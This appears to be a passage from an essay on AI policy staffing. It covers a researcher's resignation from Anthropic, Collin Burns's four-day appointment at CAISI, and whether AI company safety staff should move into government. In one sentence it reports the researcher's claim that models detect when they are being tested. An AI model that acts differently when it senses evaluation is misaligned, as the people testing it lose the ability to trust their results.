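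Joint research is a quieter way to combine the two kinds of knowledge. Pachocki and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz wrote the intelligence explosion paper with Chan and others, including academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Another co-author, Anton Korinek, has positions at both the University of Virginia and Anthropic. Insiders can tell their co-authors when an assumption is unrealistic, and academics can object when a conclusion suits the companies too well. But the collaboration didn't give readers access to company records, and the paper's main estimates relied on published research.

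### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years working on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X that received more than 100 million views, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully understood what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff did but felt trapped in a race. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he considered both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake.

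Coxon left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He said he therefore had nothing to gain from making the company look more valuable. He still owned OpenAI shares, but if his warning led to strict regulation, their value would be more likely to fall than rise. His financial position makes his sincerity easier to believe, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

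He had been at Anthropic for only four months and said he hadn't seen the company compromise on safety, but he feared competition would force it to do so later. He also said that models detect when someone is testing them, which outside researchers had already observed. The post therefore gave officials little new information about either company. Calcalist reports that he also thought preventing a global race might eventually require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. An outsider could have made this clear policy proposal just as well.

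People more senior than Coxon had given similar warnings at least four times since 2023, according to Fortune (2026). It attributes the unusual response this time to the post's reach and a more receptive political climate. Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger while still working at Anthropic, although he believed the company was trying its best. Coxon's resignation drew attention to the issue and freed him to criticise his employer, but someone who stayed could make the same basic argument about risk.

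### Collin Burns and the job at CAISI

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity, but held the job for only four days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The article cites a Washington Post report that White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon.

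The official account is different. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reports that Burns was still completing the formalities when the Commerce Department chose someone else. An official thanked him and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Neither account suggests that he lacked the technical knowledge for the job.

Officials already had political reasons to be wary of people with links to AI companies. The same month, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) described conflict-of-interest claims about Biden advisers with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major Anthropic investor. There is no evidence that the article affected the decision about Burns, but it shows how people's connections can become a political problem even when they don't currently work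 at an AI company.

The government wanted Anthropic's knowledge, since it was already using and testing the company's models. Yet the White House reportedly distrusted a man who understood how such models were made, because he had learned it at Anthropic. Giving up his equity removed a financial interest but couldn't prove that he no longer shared Anthropic's outlook.

Governments often handle this problem by keeping new officials out of decisions about their former employers for a year or two. That would have been awkward for Burns, who had worked at the two companies central to most AI policy disputes in 2026. It would be much easier to apply to a specialist on a larger team, since a colleague could handle those companies' models.

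His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the administration has not said why. Other researchers considering a move to government will have noticed how quickly both men left and how much Burns gave up to take the job.

### Should more safety staff move to government?

Some people in the AI safety community have argued that many more employees of AI companies should consider leaving for government. They argue that companies have already thought a great deal about advanced AI, and that competition limits what their policy staff can change. Governments are less sure what to do, so a well-informed newcomer could have more influence there. Supporters of this view think people who doubt they are making a difference at a company should seriously consider moving to government, though they don't want everyone to leave.

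Critics reply that the companies would lose the people most willing to object to a dangerous decision. Suppose ten people decide whether to use a risky model internally, and four would vote to delay. If two of those four leave for government and their replacements favour speed, only two of the ten will vote to delay the next model. The departures might also discourage other cautious people from joining.

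The loss would be smaller if only a few people moved. If five specialists left a company with 100 safety specialists to join a government team of 25, the company would lose 5% of its specialists and the government team would grow by 20%. Companies also pay more and hire faster, so they will probably keep attracting more specialists than governments can. But these percentages don't reflect differences between specialists, and a company may depend heavily on the one person its chief executive listens to.

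The Burns case weakens the argument for moving into government, because a new official can't help a government that won't keep them. Government jobs don't guarantee independence either. In November, the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said the White House had recently asked CAISI's officials to report to it informally. Critics worried that political pressure might affect CAISI's findings, while others thought closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money.

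A cautious employee might therefore do best to stay until a government offers a job with a start date and real authority. People who have little influence at their company, or who mainly work on proposals for new laws, have less reason to wait.

### Which policy work needs current inside knowledge?

Current inside knowledge matters most when someone has to make a decision about a particular model. The table gives a rough division.

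| Policy work | Is current inside knowledge needed? | Best place to do it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding how a company uses a new internal model | Yes | Inside the company |
| Setting and updating thresholds for automated AI R&D | Yes | Government, with regular information from companies |
| Investigating an incident | Yes, about that incident | Outside, with access to records and staff |
| Drafting laws on audits, liability or whistleblowers | Some, but past experience may be enough | Mostly outside |
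| Persuading legislators to act | Usually not, if public evidence is strong | Outside |
| Funding and staffing public institutions | No | Government |
| Preparing schools, hospitals and employers | Little, apart from early warnings | Outside |

Ball's argument is strongest for decisions made inside a company. A government can set limits on internal use, but someone at the company still has to decide, case by case, whether to give an agent access to the training code. Brundage's argument is strongest for laws that apply to every developer. Someone at OpenAI may know very little about how Google monitors its agents, and competitors would distrust any rule that person proposed.

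Officials who set thresholds need current knowledge, but they can get it without joining a company or hiring its staff. Field suggests that CAISI regularly interview researchers at the leading companies and keep their names confidential. If interviewers asked the same questions every three months, they could notice when researchers started to expect faster progress, or when people stopped reviewing AI agents' work. Interviews would be less reliable than company records, and a small team might be easy to identify from its answers. Researchers would also need assurance that their employers couldn't punish them for taking part.

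Someone who worked at an AI company a few years ago may be more useful for drafting laws than a current employee. The former employee knows how such companies make decisions, can criticise a proposal in public, and no longer has to defend the company's position.
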